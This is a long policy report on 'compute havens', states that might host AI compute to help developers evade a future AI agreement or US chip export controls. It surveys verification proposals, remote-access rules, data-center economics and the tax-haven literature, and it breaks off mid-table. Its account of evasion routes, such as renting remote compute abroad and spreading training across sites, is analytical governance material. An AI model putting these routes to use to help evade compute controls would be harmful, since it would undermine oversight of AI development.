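# Economic incentives for small and energy-rich states to host unregulated AI compute

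## What is a compute haven, and does one exist yet?

A compute haven is a state that knowingly hosts AI compute for users who want to avoid an international AI agreement or similar controls. AI compute means the specialized chips that developers use to train and run AI systems, and the data centers that house them. Suppose the major powers agree to forbid AI training runs above a certain size, and a well-funded developer wants to do a larger one anyway. No data center at home will take the job, so the developer looks for a government that stayed out of the agreement, or signed it without much conviction, and that can offer land, a lot of electricity and some confidence that inspectors won't turn up. That government can charge for this through taxes, fees, power sales or a stake in the business. But the countries behind the agreement can publicly name it as non-cooperative and take their own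 AI investment elsewhere.

The developer needs a training cluster, a set of AI chips networked closely enough to train one model together. Very large clusters are usually measured by their power draw in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, projected that by 2030 the largest training run could draw 5 GW and use tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a leading data-center chip at the time. Such a run would take about 2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps chips perform in training.

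A haven might not need anything that big. Belfield says regulators had begun to apply extra scrutiny at 10²⁶ FLOP, which is two thousand times smaller, and an agreement could set its cap at either figure or at a different one. A low cap would increase the number of possible hosts, since more countries can power a small cluster than a giant one. It would also make cheating at home easier, so evaders might not need a haven.

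Belfield uses the phrase "compute haven" by analogy with tax havens, but the worry is older than that paper. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that American cloud companies verify their customers' identities as banks do, and warned that oversight by one country alone could push customers toward places with lighter rules. An essay in Lawfare compares the problem to offshore finance and predicts that AI companies will find a steady supply of "jurisdictional arbitrage", meaning chances to choose whichever country's law suits them. Hosting a training cluster is harder than registering a shell company, however, because it takes a power station's output and hardware that very few firms can make, rather than just paperwork.

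### Permissive states, havens and deceived hosts

The same cluster could end up in a country for quite different reasons, and it matters which.

A permissive state has few rules on AI and applies them to everyone. Developers may go there for cheap power or quick permits, and most would go with or without an agreement. A compute haven knows that its tenants came to escape a restriction, and offering that escape is part of its business. A deceived host has rules, and may have joined the agreement, but its tenants lie about who they are or what they are running.

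These cases differ in how much the government knows and what it does about it, and the line can be hard to draw from outside. A government may prefer not to ask who rents the servers. In their chip rule of November 2026, US officials threaten consequences for "countries that tolerate evasion", with no need to show that anyone invited it. It seems reasonable to count a government as a haven if it has good evidence of evasion on its territory and declines to act. A government that has failed to look is closer to a deceived host, at least until someone shows it the evidence.

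The remedies also differ. A deceived host would presumably welcome inspectors and better customer checks, and a permissive state might need only a reason to legislate. Neither remedy works on a compute haven in the strict sense, where the government profits from the evasion. The only way to change its behavior is to make the business unprofitable, so the rest of this report examines the incentives of these governments.

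### No agreement limits compute

As of early December 2026, no international agreement limiting AI compute is in force, so no country can yet be a haven from one. The two countries that matter most, the United States and China, have agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed both in nearly the same words. In November the two presidents also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these agreements covers the size of a training run or the number of chips a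 country may hold.

The most ambitious current proposal is the "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for on November 30, 2026. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four guardrails: people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI stays out of the hands of bad actors. None of the four caps compute. There is no text to sign yet, since Britain hopes to secure the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. The government is putting this effort ahead of a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) adds that the United States and China have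 to take part.

A compact like this would probably send few developers abroad. Belfield expects complying with frontier AI regulation to cost a small fraction of what developing the model costs, and avoiding some paperwork and an outside audit seems a poor reason to move a cluster to an untested country. A ban could push more developers to leave, because those who cannot lawfully do a training run at home may accept much more expense and inconvenience. Demand for havens should therefore depend heavily on whether an agreement requires disclosure or prohibits training runs. This is an inference, since no agreement of either kind has been tried.

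Belfield proposes a stricter design that would make access to chips conditional on safeguards. An international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set standards for frontier AI and check that states apply them. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, member states would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to any country until it was found compliant. This follows Article III of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports in the same way. Enforcement would begin with a registry of individually numbered chips, which could start with reports from six companies, and would later add random audits and security features on the chips themselves.

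*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments would check on each other. They would first need to know where the chips are. Inspectors could visit data centers, count chips and install cameras, or verifiers could work out the rough location of new chips from how fast they respond to servers around the world. Governments would also need evidence that known chips are not doing a forbidden training run. A data center could, for instance, keep a log of its work and let a verifier re-run parts of it. It could also limit the bandwidth between groups of chips, so that they can still answer users' queries but cannot train a large model together.

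Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips first and looking for secret data centers second, because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. They mention clusters of around 5,000 chips that could jointly do a large run. Most of their methods need years of research before use, though physical inspections could start at once. Inspections need the host's consent, which a haven would withhold, so restraining a haven would depend mainly on controlling chip sales.

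### Why a haven needs imported chips

An energy-rich state already has the electricity for a cluster, but it has to import the chips. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the AI chip supply chain, all of them in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. China is building its own supply, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by AsiaOne, says it is "probably many years behind". Bessent is an interested party, and if he is underestimating China, a haven could eventually buy chips there, provided that China had stayed outside the agreement or was willing to overlook the sales.

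Belfield is confident that this bottleneck would stop havens from forming, because exporting states would have little reason to sell chips to a country that plans to undercut their security and their companies. This seems right for the exporters as a group, but less obviously so for each seller, who collects the full price of a shipment and bears only a small part of the harm.

Belfield also argues that chips are hard to stockpile, since each generation is soon out of date and a buyer who loses access to new ones falls behind. That holds as long as everyone else keeps advancing. If an agreement slowed training elsewhere, old chips would stay useful for longer, and a state that had filled its data centers before the agreement took effect would be in a better position than Belfield suggests.

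### Export controls, the nearest thing to a test

Since October 2022, the United States has required an export license, meaning government permission, to send advanced AI chips to China. Of the restrictions now in force, this is the closest to a limit on AI compute. Buyers who cannot get the chips they want because of it rent access from hosts, and the US government is trying to stop this. Most of the evidence on compute havens has to come from this case.

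The controls apply to companies as well as countries. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), a firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, needs a license to install these chips anywhere in the world. For years, though, the controls did not cover renting computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this gap to 2009, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent time on one in a third country, and some did so in Southeast Asia.

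The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close the gap in November 2026. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centers anywhere need a license to supply "significant" computing power from advanced chips to companies from the embargoed countries or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting the work among linked sites. The rule also covers chips already installed if their owner later starts renting them to restricted customers. BIS now requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and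 Brazil, where it considers diversion more likely than in most countries. As recently as 2024, Belfield wrote that most assessments found diversion small.

No compute haven exists in the strict sense. In the looser sense of a state that knowingly helps users avoid export controls, the record up to November 2026 is unclear. According to Wiley Rein's account of the old law, the hosts were renting out capacity that US rules did not restrict, which makes them look more like permissive states than havens. BIS seems to see some of that history differently, and Morrison Foerster calls its assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". A licensing deadline in mid-February 2027 will provide a better test. Data centers that were already serving restricted customers have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a license. If some continue without one and their governments know about it,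 those governments will fit the looser definition.

Even a clear case would be imperfect evidence about an AI agreement, because export controls sort users mainly by nationality and depend little on what anyone is training. An American company can install a cluster of any size in Malaysia if its supplier reports the shipment, regardless of how dangerous the resulting model might be. A Chinese company above the threshold needs a license even for a harmless model, with an exception for the recommendation systems that shops and social media use. BIS justifies the controls by citing the military and intelligence uses of AI, and it wants American technology to keep spreading everywhere else.

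The companies evading an agreement would therefore differ from those evading export controls, and it isn't obvious whether demand for havens would rise or fall. Export controls shut out Chinese companies, which have plenty of money and a government that doesn't think they are doing anything wrong. An agreement that included China would remove that government's protection and probably much of the demand. But it could also bind the American laboratories, which have even larger budgets, and any that broke the agreement would be a richer customer than any haven has had.

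Buyers shut out by today's chip controls also have a legal alternative. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption against licensing certain chips for China with case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). According to Bessent, Chinese firms may buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 under license, but have ordered few of them while China builds its own chips. When these firms pay to get around the controls, they are therefore paying for something better than they can buy legally. A developer under a worldwide ban on large training runs would have no legal alternative for the run itself, and might pay much more. It might also find fewer sellers if all the states that make the chips had signed on to the ban.

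## What does a gigawatt of AI compute earn, and how much of it stays in the host country?

At late-2026 prices, a 1 GW AI data center could take in about $24 billion in its first year at full operation in the compliant market, which is open to buyers who meet the applicable export controls or agreement rules. A host country that supplied only the electricity and the land would keep about 1 percent of that revenue. A host that also taxed the profits or owned part of the site could keep much more. However, it would be competing with countries that give data centers tax breaks, and as an owner it would share the losses when chip rents fall.

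### The Carnegie model

The revenue figure comes from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Its model compares the same hypothetical 100 MW data center in ten countries over twelve years to find out why AI companies build where they do.

In the model, a large American cloud company pays for the site from its own cash, fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips and replaces the chips every four years. The model subtracts estimated operating costs, investment and taxes from estimated revenue each year, and discounts future cash at 6 percent a year after inflation, roughly what big technology companies pay for capital. At the end it adds a terminal value of eight times the site's average annual earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. The total, called life cycle value, is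 about $10 billion for the American site.

To estimate revenue, the paper assumes that an hour on one GPU (the kind of chip that does most AI work) initially rents for $10 and that customers use the chips 70 percent of the time. Each GPU then earns about $5,100 a month. The paper puts revenue for the whole site at nearly $200 million a month at full operation, which implies about 39,000 GPUs. That count may be low. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, equates 100 MW with about 48,000 of the slightly newer GB300s, which would earn $245 million a month at the same price and usage.

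Most costs are proportional to the amount of computing, so Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider the analysis similar for a 1 GW site. Ten times $200 million a month is $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year.

The site's revenue would soon fall, because chips rent for less as better ones come out. According to the paper, monthly revenue at the 100 MW site could drop into the tens of millions of dollars before the owner replaces the chips. At $50 million a month per 100 MW, a 1 GW site would earn $6 billion a year, a quarter of its opening rate.

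The paper calls its conclusions tentative and treats the trends as more reliable than any single figure. Much of the relevant data is proprietary, and revenue is harder to estimate than cost. The paper assumes that compute earns the same in every country. In its comparison of cloud prices, this held to within about 10 percent except in South Korea, where prices were 23 percent higher. It also assumes that each new generation of chips will be about as profitable as the last, and finds that an error of a few percentage points in the underlying trends changes the result considerably.

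Two of the assumptions look much too generous for a compute haven. A state that loses access to imported chips may get only one generation of them, so it would have about four productive years instead of twelve, and then an aging building to sell. Its investors would also want a return far above 6 percent. The Carnegie figures are therefore best read as estimates for a well-connected, law-abiding host.

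### Why cheap power attracts little investment

Phillips-Robins and colleagues then changed one condition at a time and recorded how much life cycle value the American site lost. The last column shows their results multiplied by ten.

| Change | Loss, 100 MW site | Loss, scaled to 1 GW |
|---|---:|---:|
| Site opens one year late | $543 million | $5.4 billion |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million | $4.4 billion |
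| Site loses typical state tax incentives | $338 million | $3.4 billion |
| Moderate tariff on servers | $172 million | $1.7 billion |
| Hot climate makes cooling less efficient | $60 million | $0.6 billion |
| Natural gas price doubles | $20 million | $0.2 billion |

The paper rounds the first figure to $550 million. It concludes that time to power, the time from a project's approval to its first running chips, matters more than anything else a government can influence. A late site loses its most valuable months of revenue while part of the investment sits idle.

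A 50 percent increase in the electricity price costs a 100 MW site $221 million, and a 100 percent increase costs it $441 million. If price cuts have a proportional effect, a state that provided free electricity would add about $441 million to the site's value, which would not make up for opening a year late. Cheap gas is worth even less, although the gas figure covers only sites that run their own turbines while they wait for a grid connection.

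The ranking depends on which changes one compares. British industrial power costs about three times as much as American power, and by the same linear extrapolation, tripling the power price would cost an American site $882 million, well over the cost of a year's delay. Expensive power can therefore rule a country out, but cheap power is a weaker attraction because American power is already fairly cheap, which leaves little to save.

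In *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, the AI governance research group GovAI compared a 100 MW site in the United States with one in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Total costs were about the same, and energy was cheaper in the United States. GovAI suggests that American interest in the UAE may instead reflect subsidies, other business opportunities or a wish to hedge against delays at home.

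Developers will pay a premium for power they can have soon. By the Carnegie paper's estimate, a company should accept at least double the American electricity price to open one year earlier. An energy-rich state with spare generating capacity and a quick permit office therefore has much more to sell than one with cheap gas in the ground and no power station.

A 5 percent rise in revenue raises life cycle value by about 8.5 percent, more than twice the UAE's entire 3.5 percent advantage over the United States as a location. If buyers shut out of the compliant market pay even modestly more, a haven would gain more than it would from free electricity.

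### What a gigawatt costs

Estimates of the cost of building 1 GW run from about $27 billion to $60 billion. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers by satellite, gives a typical figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of power reaching the servers. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that and everything else for $14 billion. Epoch's figure is nearer $30 billion per gigawatt of the whole facility's draw, which includes cooling and other equipment, so part of the range in estimates comes from differences in which power is counted.

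The brokerage Bernstein estimated that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Nvidia's estimate was $50–60 billion, which may have assumed future chips, and newer chips do cost more. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* cites the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles the servers, for the $47 billion cost of a site using Nvidia's next generation of chips. The site would hold up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion for the racks alone.

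Real projects fall toward the lower end. Stargate Abilene, a Texas site built for OpenAI with a planned capacity of 1.2 GW, should cost $32 billion, or about $27 billion per gigawatt, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Stargate UAE will cost more than $30 billion, according to the country's AI minister (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*).

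Hardware accounts for most of the cost in all of these estimates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America figure of 80 percent of capital cost, while Epoch's breakdown gives 68 percent. Hardware also costs about the same everywhere, so a host has little room to offer lower costs. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts construction at about $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States. The difference for 1 GW is $4 billion, only about an eighth of the hardware bill.

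In a separate model of a 1 GW American site, Epoch AI spreads the cost over the life of the equipment and estimates it at about $8.5 billion a year, including electricity, upkeep and the cost of capital. The estimate depends heavily on how quickly the chips lose their value. The site costs $13 billion a year if the chips have a three-year life and $7 billion if they have a seven-year life.

Electricity costs are a small share of revenue. Epoch assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $0.6 billion a year. Bernstein uses 15 cents and assumes the site draws full power all year, which gives $1.3 billion. These costs are between 2 and 6 percent of $24 billion in revenue. Carnegie's estimate is below 5 percent of revenue in its main scenario and below 10 percent in general. The same power bill would take a larger share once rents have fallen.

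### Rental prices moved sharply in 2026

All of these accounts depend on the price of a GPU-hour, which has been unstable. SemiAnalysis reports that one-year contract prices for Nvidia's H100, already an old chip, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most people in the industry had expected them to fall.

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put rental prices for the two main models of the newer Blackwell chips at $9.52 and $10.85 in late November. SpaceX, which now rents out AI chips on a large scale, had just cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from more than $15 to between $10 and $12, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Elon Musk, its chief executive, said that smaller deployments were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive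 (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). Musk has compute to sell, so his claim deserves some caution. If he is right, the developers a haven would hope to attract are in the more expensive part of the market, because large training runs need tightly connected chips.

Carnegie's $10 therefore still looks about right as a market price, and at least one large deal supports the revenue estimate. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Tennessee (Constantin 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the capacity of the site's gas turbines at roughly 460 MW. The rent comes to about $270 million a month per 100 MW if the site used all of that power, and more if it used less.

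### What a host can charge for

Host revenue is the part of a data center's income that stays in the host country. It can come from profit on power sales, rent for land, wages, taxes, license fees or returns to local owners.

On Epoch's assumptions, a site with 1 GW of servers uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. The host gains only the margin between the price it charges and what the electricity cost to generate, or what another customer would have paid. Each cent of margin per kilowatt-hour brings in $71 million a year. A country with a dam far from any city could keep most of the price, while one that has to burn gas it could have exported might gain very little.

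Stargate Abilene occupies 875 acres. At the average American price for data-center land in 2024, about $244,000 an acre, a site that size would sell for $214 million. If the yearly rent were 6 percent of that price, the land would earn $13 million a year.

Wages bring the host country little income once a data center is built. About 3,000 people were working on the Abilene site in July 2025, but construction takes only about two years, and few people remain afterward. Bernstein treats labor as a negligible part of running costs. Even 1,000 permanent staff on $100,000 each would earn a total of $0.1 billion a year, and in a small country many of the specialists would probably be foreigners.

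Taxes could bring in much more, but established hosts have been giving them up. Most American states exempt data-center equipment from sales tax, so Epoch's model sets that tax to zero and also allows for lower property tax. Carnegie estimates typical state incentives at $338 million per 100 MW, which is a rough measure of what a state forgoes over the life of a site. India has announced a tax holiday for foreign-owned AI data centers, though it had not taken effect by June 2026. American companies that used it would still owe American tax on their worldwide profits, so some of the revenue India gives up could go to the US Treasury.

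A haven would also have trouble taxing profits, because a developer that trains its own model on its own chips makes no sale in the host country. The Carnegie paper counts what the chips could have earned as an imputed rent, but a tax office would have to negotiate that number with the company, which would want it to be low. Charging by the chip or by the megawatt would be easier. A 1 percent import duty on $30 billion of hardware would raise $300 million, more than most hosts could hope to make on a year's electricity, and customs officers would need only the invoice to assess it.

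**License fees.** In the compliant market, a government can hardly charge for permission alone while its rivals offer incentives, but it might be able to charge for speed. If opening a 1 GW site a year earlier is worth $5.4 billion, a developer should be willing to pay part of that for a quick permit and a guaranteed grid connection. The developer would pay only once, however, and only while other countries are slower.

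A state can also own part of the business. According to Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* (2025), Khazna, which has more than 70 percent of the Emirati data-center market, belongs mostly to the Emirati AI company G42 and used to belong to the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala. A share in the building earns rent, while a share in the chips earns part of the $24 billion but loses value every time Nvidia releases a better one.

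### Three hosts compared

A rough calculation for a 1 GW site can combine these channels, using Epoch's estimate that the site costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. It assumes that the host earns a margin of 3 cents on each kilowatt-hour and collects $13 million in rent for the land. If the host taxes profits, it takes 15 percent of what the site earns above its costs. If it also owns a third of the site, it receives a third of what is left after tax, or bears a third of the loss. The margin, the tax rate and the one-third share are illustrative.

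The $6 billion revenue level represents a year when the chips are old and rents have dropped. The $24 billion level is the opening rate in the Carnegie model. The $12 billion level is closer to what a large long-term contract might pay. SemiAnalysis finds that owners who sign four- or five-year contracts usually lock in annual returns in the teens. A $44 billion site would need about $12 billion a year to return 15 percent, if the owner writes off the hardware over five years and the rest over fifteen.

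| What the host does | Site earns $6 billion | Site earns $12 billion | Site earns $24 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sells power and land | $0.2 billion (4%) | $0.2 billion (2%) | $0.2 billion (1%) |
| Also taxes profits | $0.2 billion (4%) | $0.8 billion (6%) | $2.6 billion (11%) |
| Also owns a third of the site | loses $0.6 billion | $1.7 billion (15%) | $6.9 billion (29%) |

A host that sells only power and land has a steady income but earns nothing extra when AI booms. A host that collects taxes does well in good years. A host that owns a third of the site earns the most when prices are high, but it would have to pay nearly $15 billion of the $44 billion cost, unless the developer gave it the shares in return for permits and power. Epoch's $8.5 billion already includes an ordinary return on capital, so the last row counts only what the state would earn above that return.

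An owner can also lose its tenant. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic supplied almost a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and from early 2027 the contract can end on 90 days' notice. SpaceX can look for other customers in the world's largest AI market, but a small state with one tenant and a reputation for evading rules would have a harder time finding a replacement.

### Where the rest of the money goes

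In a year when a gigawatt of AI compute earns $12 billion, a host that sells only power and land receives about $200 million, and the other $11.8 billion goes to others. Much of that pays for chips. If the owner depreciates $30 billion of hardware at Epoch's rate of 24% a year, the hardware costs about $7 billion annually. Nvidia and its suppliers are paid for the hardware when the servers ship, before the host has sold any electricity.

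If the owner has borrowed, lenders are paid next. The consultancy BCG describes a $38 billion debt sale for two sites tied to the software company Oracle, and a venture for Meta's Hyperion data center that borrowed at 6.58 percent. At that rate, $30 billion of debt costs about $2 billion a year in interest, nearly nine times what the host makes from power and land. The owners of the chips keep the remaining revenue.

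A haven's investors would probably demand a higher return. If they required 15 percent, the $12 billion year would only just satisfy them, and any tax would push their return below that. The host country might then be unable to collect the $0.8 billion in the second row of the table unless customers paid more than the compliant-market price.

Competition also keeps the host's share low. A developer that dislikes the UAE's terms can go to Texas, so the UAE's 3.5 percent advantage limits what its government can ask. For a 1 GW site with a life cycle value of about $100 billion, the limit is about $3.5 billion over the life of the project. Texas would be closed to a haven's customers, so a haven might be able to charge far more than the compliant market allows, at least until a second haven opened.

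## Why do small states sell permissive law?

Customers would use a compute haven to get legal permission for a training run that they could not get at home, since they could buy electricity and land in many countries. A government can grant that permission at almost no cost. Small states have sold other kinds of legal status to foreigners for decades, including company registrations, ship flags, passports and internet domain names. The income a state earns from its power to make law is a sovereignty rent.

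Palan (2002), in *Tax Havens and the Commercialization of State Sovereignty*, treats tax havens as the states that perfected the sale of permissive law. Palan writes that most of the roughly seventy havens at the time did little finance of their own and served as booking centers for the larger markets of London, New York and Tokyo. Havens can charge very little for such a service because it costs so little to provide. Registering a trust in the Cayman Islands costs $500, plus $500 a year, according to Laffitte (2024), in *The Market for Tax Havens*. Registering additional trusts requires no extra land or machinery.

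Small states can sell freedom from other restrictions on business as well as low tax rates. Eden and Kudrle's definition of havens covers both, so it would include a state that sold permission to train AI models.

Palan traces havens to lawyers and officials who were trying to fit national law, which stops at the border, to a world market, rather than to the growth of taxes and regulation after the Second World War. Roughly, a company that trades in twenty countries needs a legal home, and the law came to accept a home where the company does hardly anything. A state can therefore sell legal residence to companies whose physical activity is elsewhere.

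Laffitte gives taxes a larger role, at least in the timing. Laffitte dated the offshore laws of 48 havens from tax lawyers' guidebooks and other records, then compared the dates with the demand each country faced, measured by tax levels abroad. Large countries counted for more, as did nearby ones, because leaked records of over 800,000 offshore entities show that use of a haven falls roughly in proportion to distance. Because havens could themselves affect foreign tax rates, Laffitte used rates predicted from changes in democracy and in the ideology of heads of government. A rise in demand of one standard deviation made a very small country 97 percent more likely to become a haven. The effect shrank with country size and disappeared for countries above the smallest quarter.

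The two accounts are compatible, since Palan explains why permissive law is sold and Laffitte explains which states start selling it and when. A ban on large training runs would cause a similar jump in demand. If states respond as they did to foreign taxes, the absence of compute havens today is weak evidence of how many would appear after a ban.

### Why small size helps

In an invented example, two countries both tax company profits at 25 percent. Multinationals would move $50 billion of profits, on paper, to either country if it cut its rate to 5 percent, but the lower rate would have to apply to domestic companies too.

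| | Large country | Small country |
|---|---:|---:|
| Domestic profits | $1,000 billion | $1 billion |
| Revenue at 25% | $250 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Revenue at 5%, including the foreign profits | $52.5 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Result of the cut | loses $197.5 billion | gains $2.3 billion |

The small country collects ten times as much as before, while the large one gives up most of its revenue to attract the same $50 billion in foreign profits. A tax cut raises revenue if the tax collected on foreign profits at the new rate exceeds the tax lost on domestic profits. Here, a country gains 5 percent of $50 billion, or $2.5 billion, and loses 20 percent of its domestic profits, so the cut raises revenue for any country with less than $12.5 billion in domestic profits.

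Other countries lose more than the haven gains. If the $50 billion came from a country that taxed it at 25 percent, that country would lose $12.5 billion and the haven would collect $2.5 billion. *Tax competition with parasitic tax havens* (Slemrod and Wilson, 2009) models havens that gain revenue at other countries' expense, while those countries spend further resources trying to stop the loss. In the model, the smaller countries choose to become havens.

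Laffitte adds that an offshore sector draws people and money away from the rest of the economy. A small economy loses less from this, and it gains about as much as a big country would, because the customers don't bring factories with them. Laffitte estimates that becoming a haven added 3.4 percentage points a year to per-person income growth over ten years.

Actual tax receipts fit the example fairly well. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) estimates, by comparing profits with wages, that multinationals shifted $616 billion to havens in 2015. That was 36 percent of the profits they made outside their home countries, with a plausible range of 22 to 43 percent. Foreign companies in Ireland reported about $8 of profit for every dollar of wages, while local companies reported about 70 cents, a gap too wide for differences in equipment or industry to explain. The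 paper also finds that havens tend to collect more corporate tax, relative to national income, than countries with high rates. Malta, Puerto Rico, Ireland and Luxembourg got over half of their corporate tax from shifted profits.

The example depends on the lower rate applying to everyone. A large country could keep 25 percent for its own companies and offer 5 percent only to foreign ones, which tax officials call ring-fencing. Many have tried something similar. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, found 47 preferential tax regimes among its own members and pressed them to change. Small states are the natural sellers partly because larger ones have trouble limiting the offer to foreigners.

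### Havens are also well governed

Small size alone does not make a state a tax haven. *Overview of the Characteristics of Tax Havens* (Dharmapala, 2023) classifies only 31 of 75 countries and territories with fewer than a million people as havens.

In *Which Countries Become Tax Havens?*, Dharmapala and Hines (2006) studied what distinguishes tax havens from other countries. Their data cover 209 countries and territories whose quality of government the World Bank scored in 2004, including 33 of the 41 havens on an established list. Their index averages the scores for political stability, government effectiveness, rule of law, control of corruption, and citizens' voice, and has a world average of zero and a standard deviation of one. They left out the Bank's score for regulatory quality because some of the surveys behind it include questions about taxes.

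Havens averaged 0.73 on this index, almost one standard deviation above other countries. Havens are also richer than average, so Dharmapala and Hines ran a regression that controlled for income, population, region, UN membership, access to the sea and distance from the main capital-exporting countries. For a typical country with under a million people, improving the quality of government from Brazil's level to Portugal's raised the probability of being a haven from 24 to 63 percent.

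Dharmapala and Hines think credibility explains why tax havens tend to be well governed. A low tax rate attracts investors only if they believe that it will last and that the government won't seize what they own. To test this, they divided 60 countries into a better-governed and a worse-governed half and looked at where American companies had invested in 1999. In the better-governed half, a tax rate one percentage point lower was associated with about 7 percent more investment. In the worse-governed half, the difference was under 2 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A badly governed state that cuts its taxes would apparently attract little extra investment, which may be why so few try.

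### Cause or selection?

The regression alone cannot show that good government leads countries to become havens, because the money havens earn might pay for better government, or a third factor might produce both. Dharmapala and Hines tried to address this by using the origin of each country's legal system, such as British or French law, to predict its quality of government. Countries acquired their legal systems long before modern taxes existed, so haven status cannot have determined which system they got. The estimated effect was at least as strong as in the original regression.

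Using legal origin to estimate the effect of good government on haven status works only if legal origin affects haven status solely through the quality of government, which is doubtful. About three fifths of havens are former British colonies, compared with a quarter of other countries, and Dharmapala notes that some historians attribute this to specific British precedents on where a company is resident for tax. If those precedents attracted offshore business directly, the estimate would wrongly count their effect as an effect of good government.

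Dharmapala and Hines seem to have become more cautious about cause and effect. The summary of their working paper describes the "impact" of governance, while the published version, *Which countries become tax havens?* (2009), describes an "association". Dharmapala's later review points out that comparing countries at one date cannot show what changed when a state became a haven, although scores of bureaucratic efficiency from the early 1980s do predict current haven status. In a master's thesis, Flystveit and Oyna replaced the yes-or-no list of havens with an index of financial secrecy and found no clear causal link from governance to haven status.

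The list of havens is probably also skewed towards successful ones, since a state that passes haven laws and attracts no clients may never appear on it. Dharmapala and Hines also left Liberia out of their regressions, because it was a haven long before a civil war ruined its government, and including it would have weakened the result. The evidence is stronger for the claim that customers prefer well-governed havens than for the claim that good government makes a state want to be one. For compute havens, customers' preferences may matter most.

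Compute havens might be less respectable than tax havens, because multinationals' use of tax havens is mostly lawful and public, whereas a developer who goes abroad to escape a ban may be breaking the law at home. Dharmapala and Hines found that countries the OECD accused of facilitating money laundering (0.51) and those that offer ships a "flag of convenience" (0.38) had lower governance scores than tax havens, though both scores were above the world average. These lists overlap with the list of tax havens, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a disreputable trade attracts somewhat weaker governments while remaining closed to the weakest.

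### What the fees are worth

Anguilla, a British territory of about 15,000 people, is the clearest recent example of a place earning a sovereignty rent. It controls internet addresses ending in .ai, which technology companies began seeking in large numbers after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Before then, the addresses rarely brought in more than 5 percent of government revenue, according to UWI Five Islands' *Anguilla strikes digital gold*.

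Anguilla earned 230.5 million Eastern Caribbean dollars (EC$), or about US$85 million, from .ai domains in 2025, according to Anguilla Focus' *.ai domain surge brings EC$230m windfall to Anguilla in 2025*. The Government of Anguilla's *2026 Estimates of Recurrent Revenue, Expenditure & Capital* (2026) put total recurrent revenue for 2025 at EC$560.4 million, so the domain supplied about 41 percent. The domain revenue was roughly US$5,700 per resident and forty times what the island collected in taxes on income and profits. Anguilla Focus reported in July 2026 that the domain had earned another EC$196.8 million in the first half of that year.

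The same budget has entries for other kinds of legal status, and they earn almost nothing.

| Source of income | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anguilla: .ai addresses, 2025 | EC$230.5 million | 41% of recurrent revenue |
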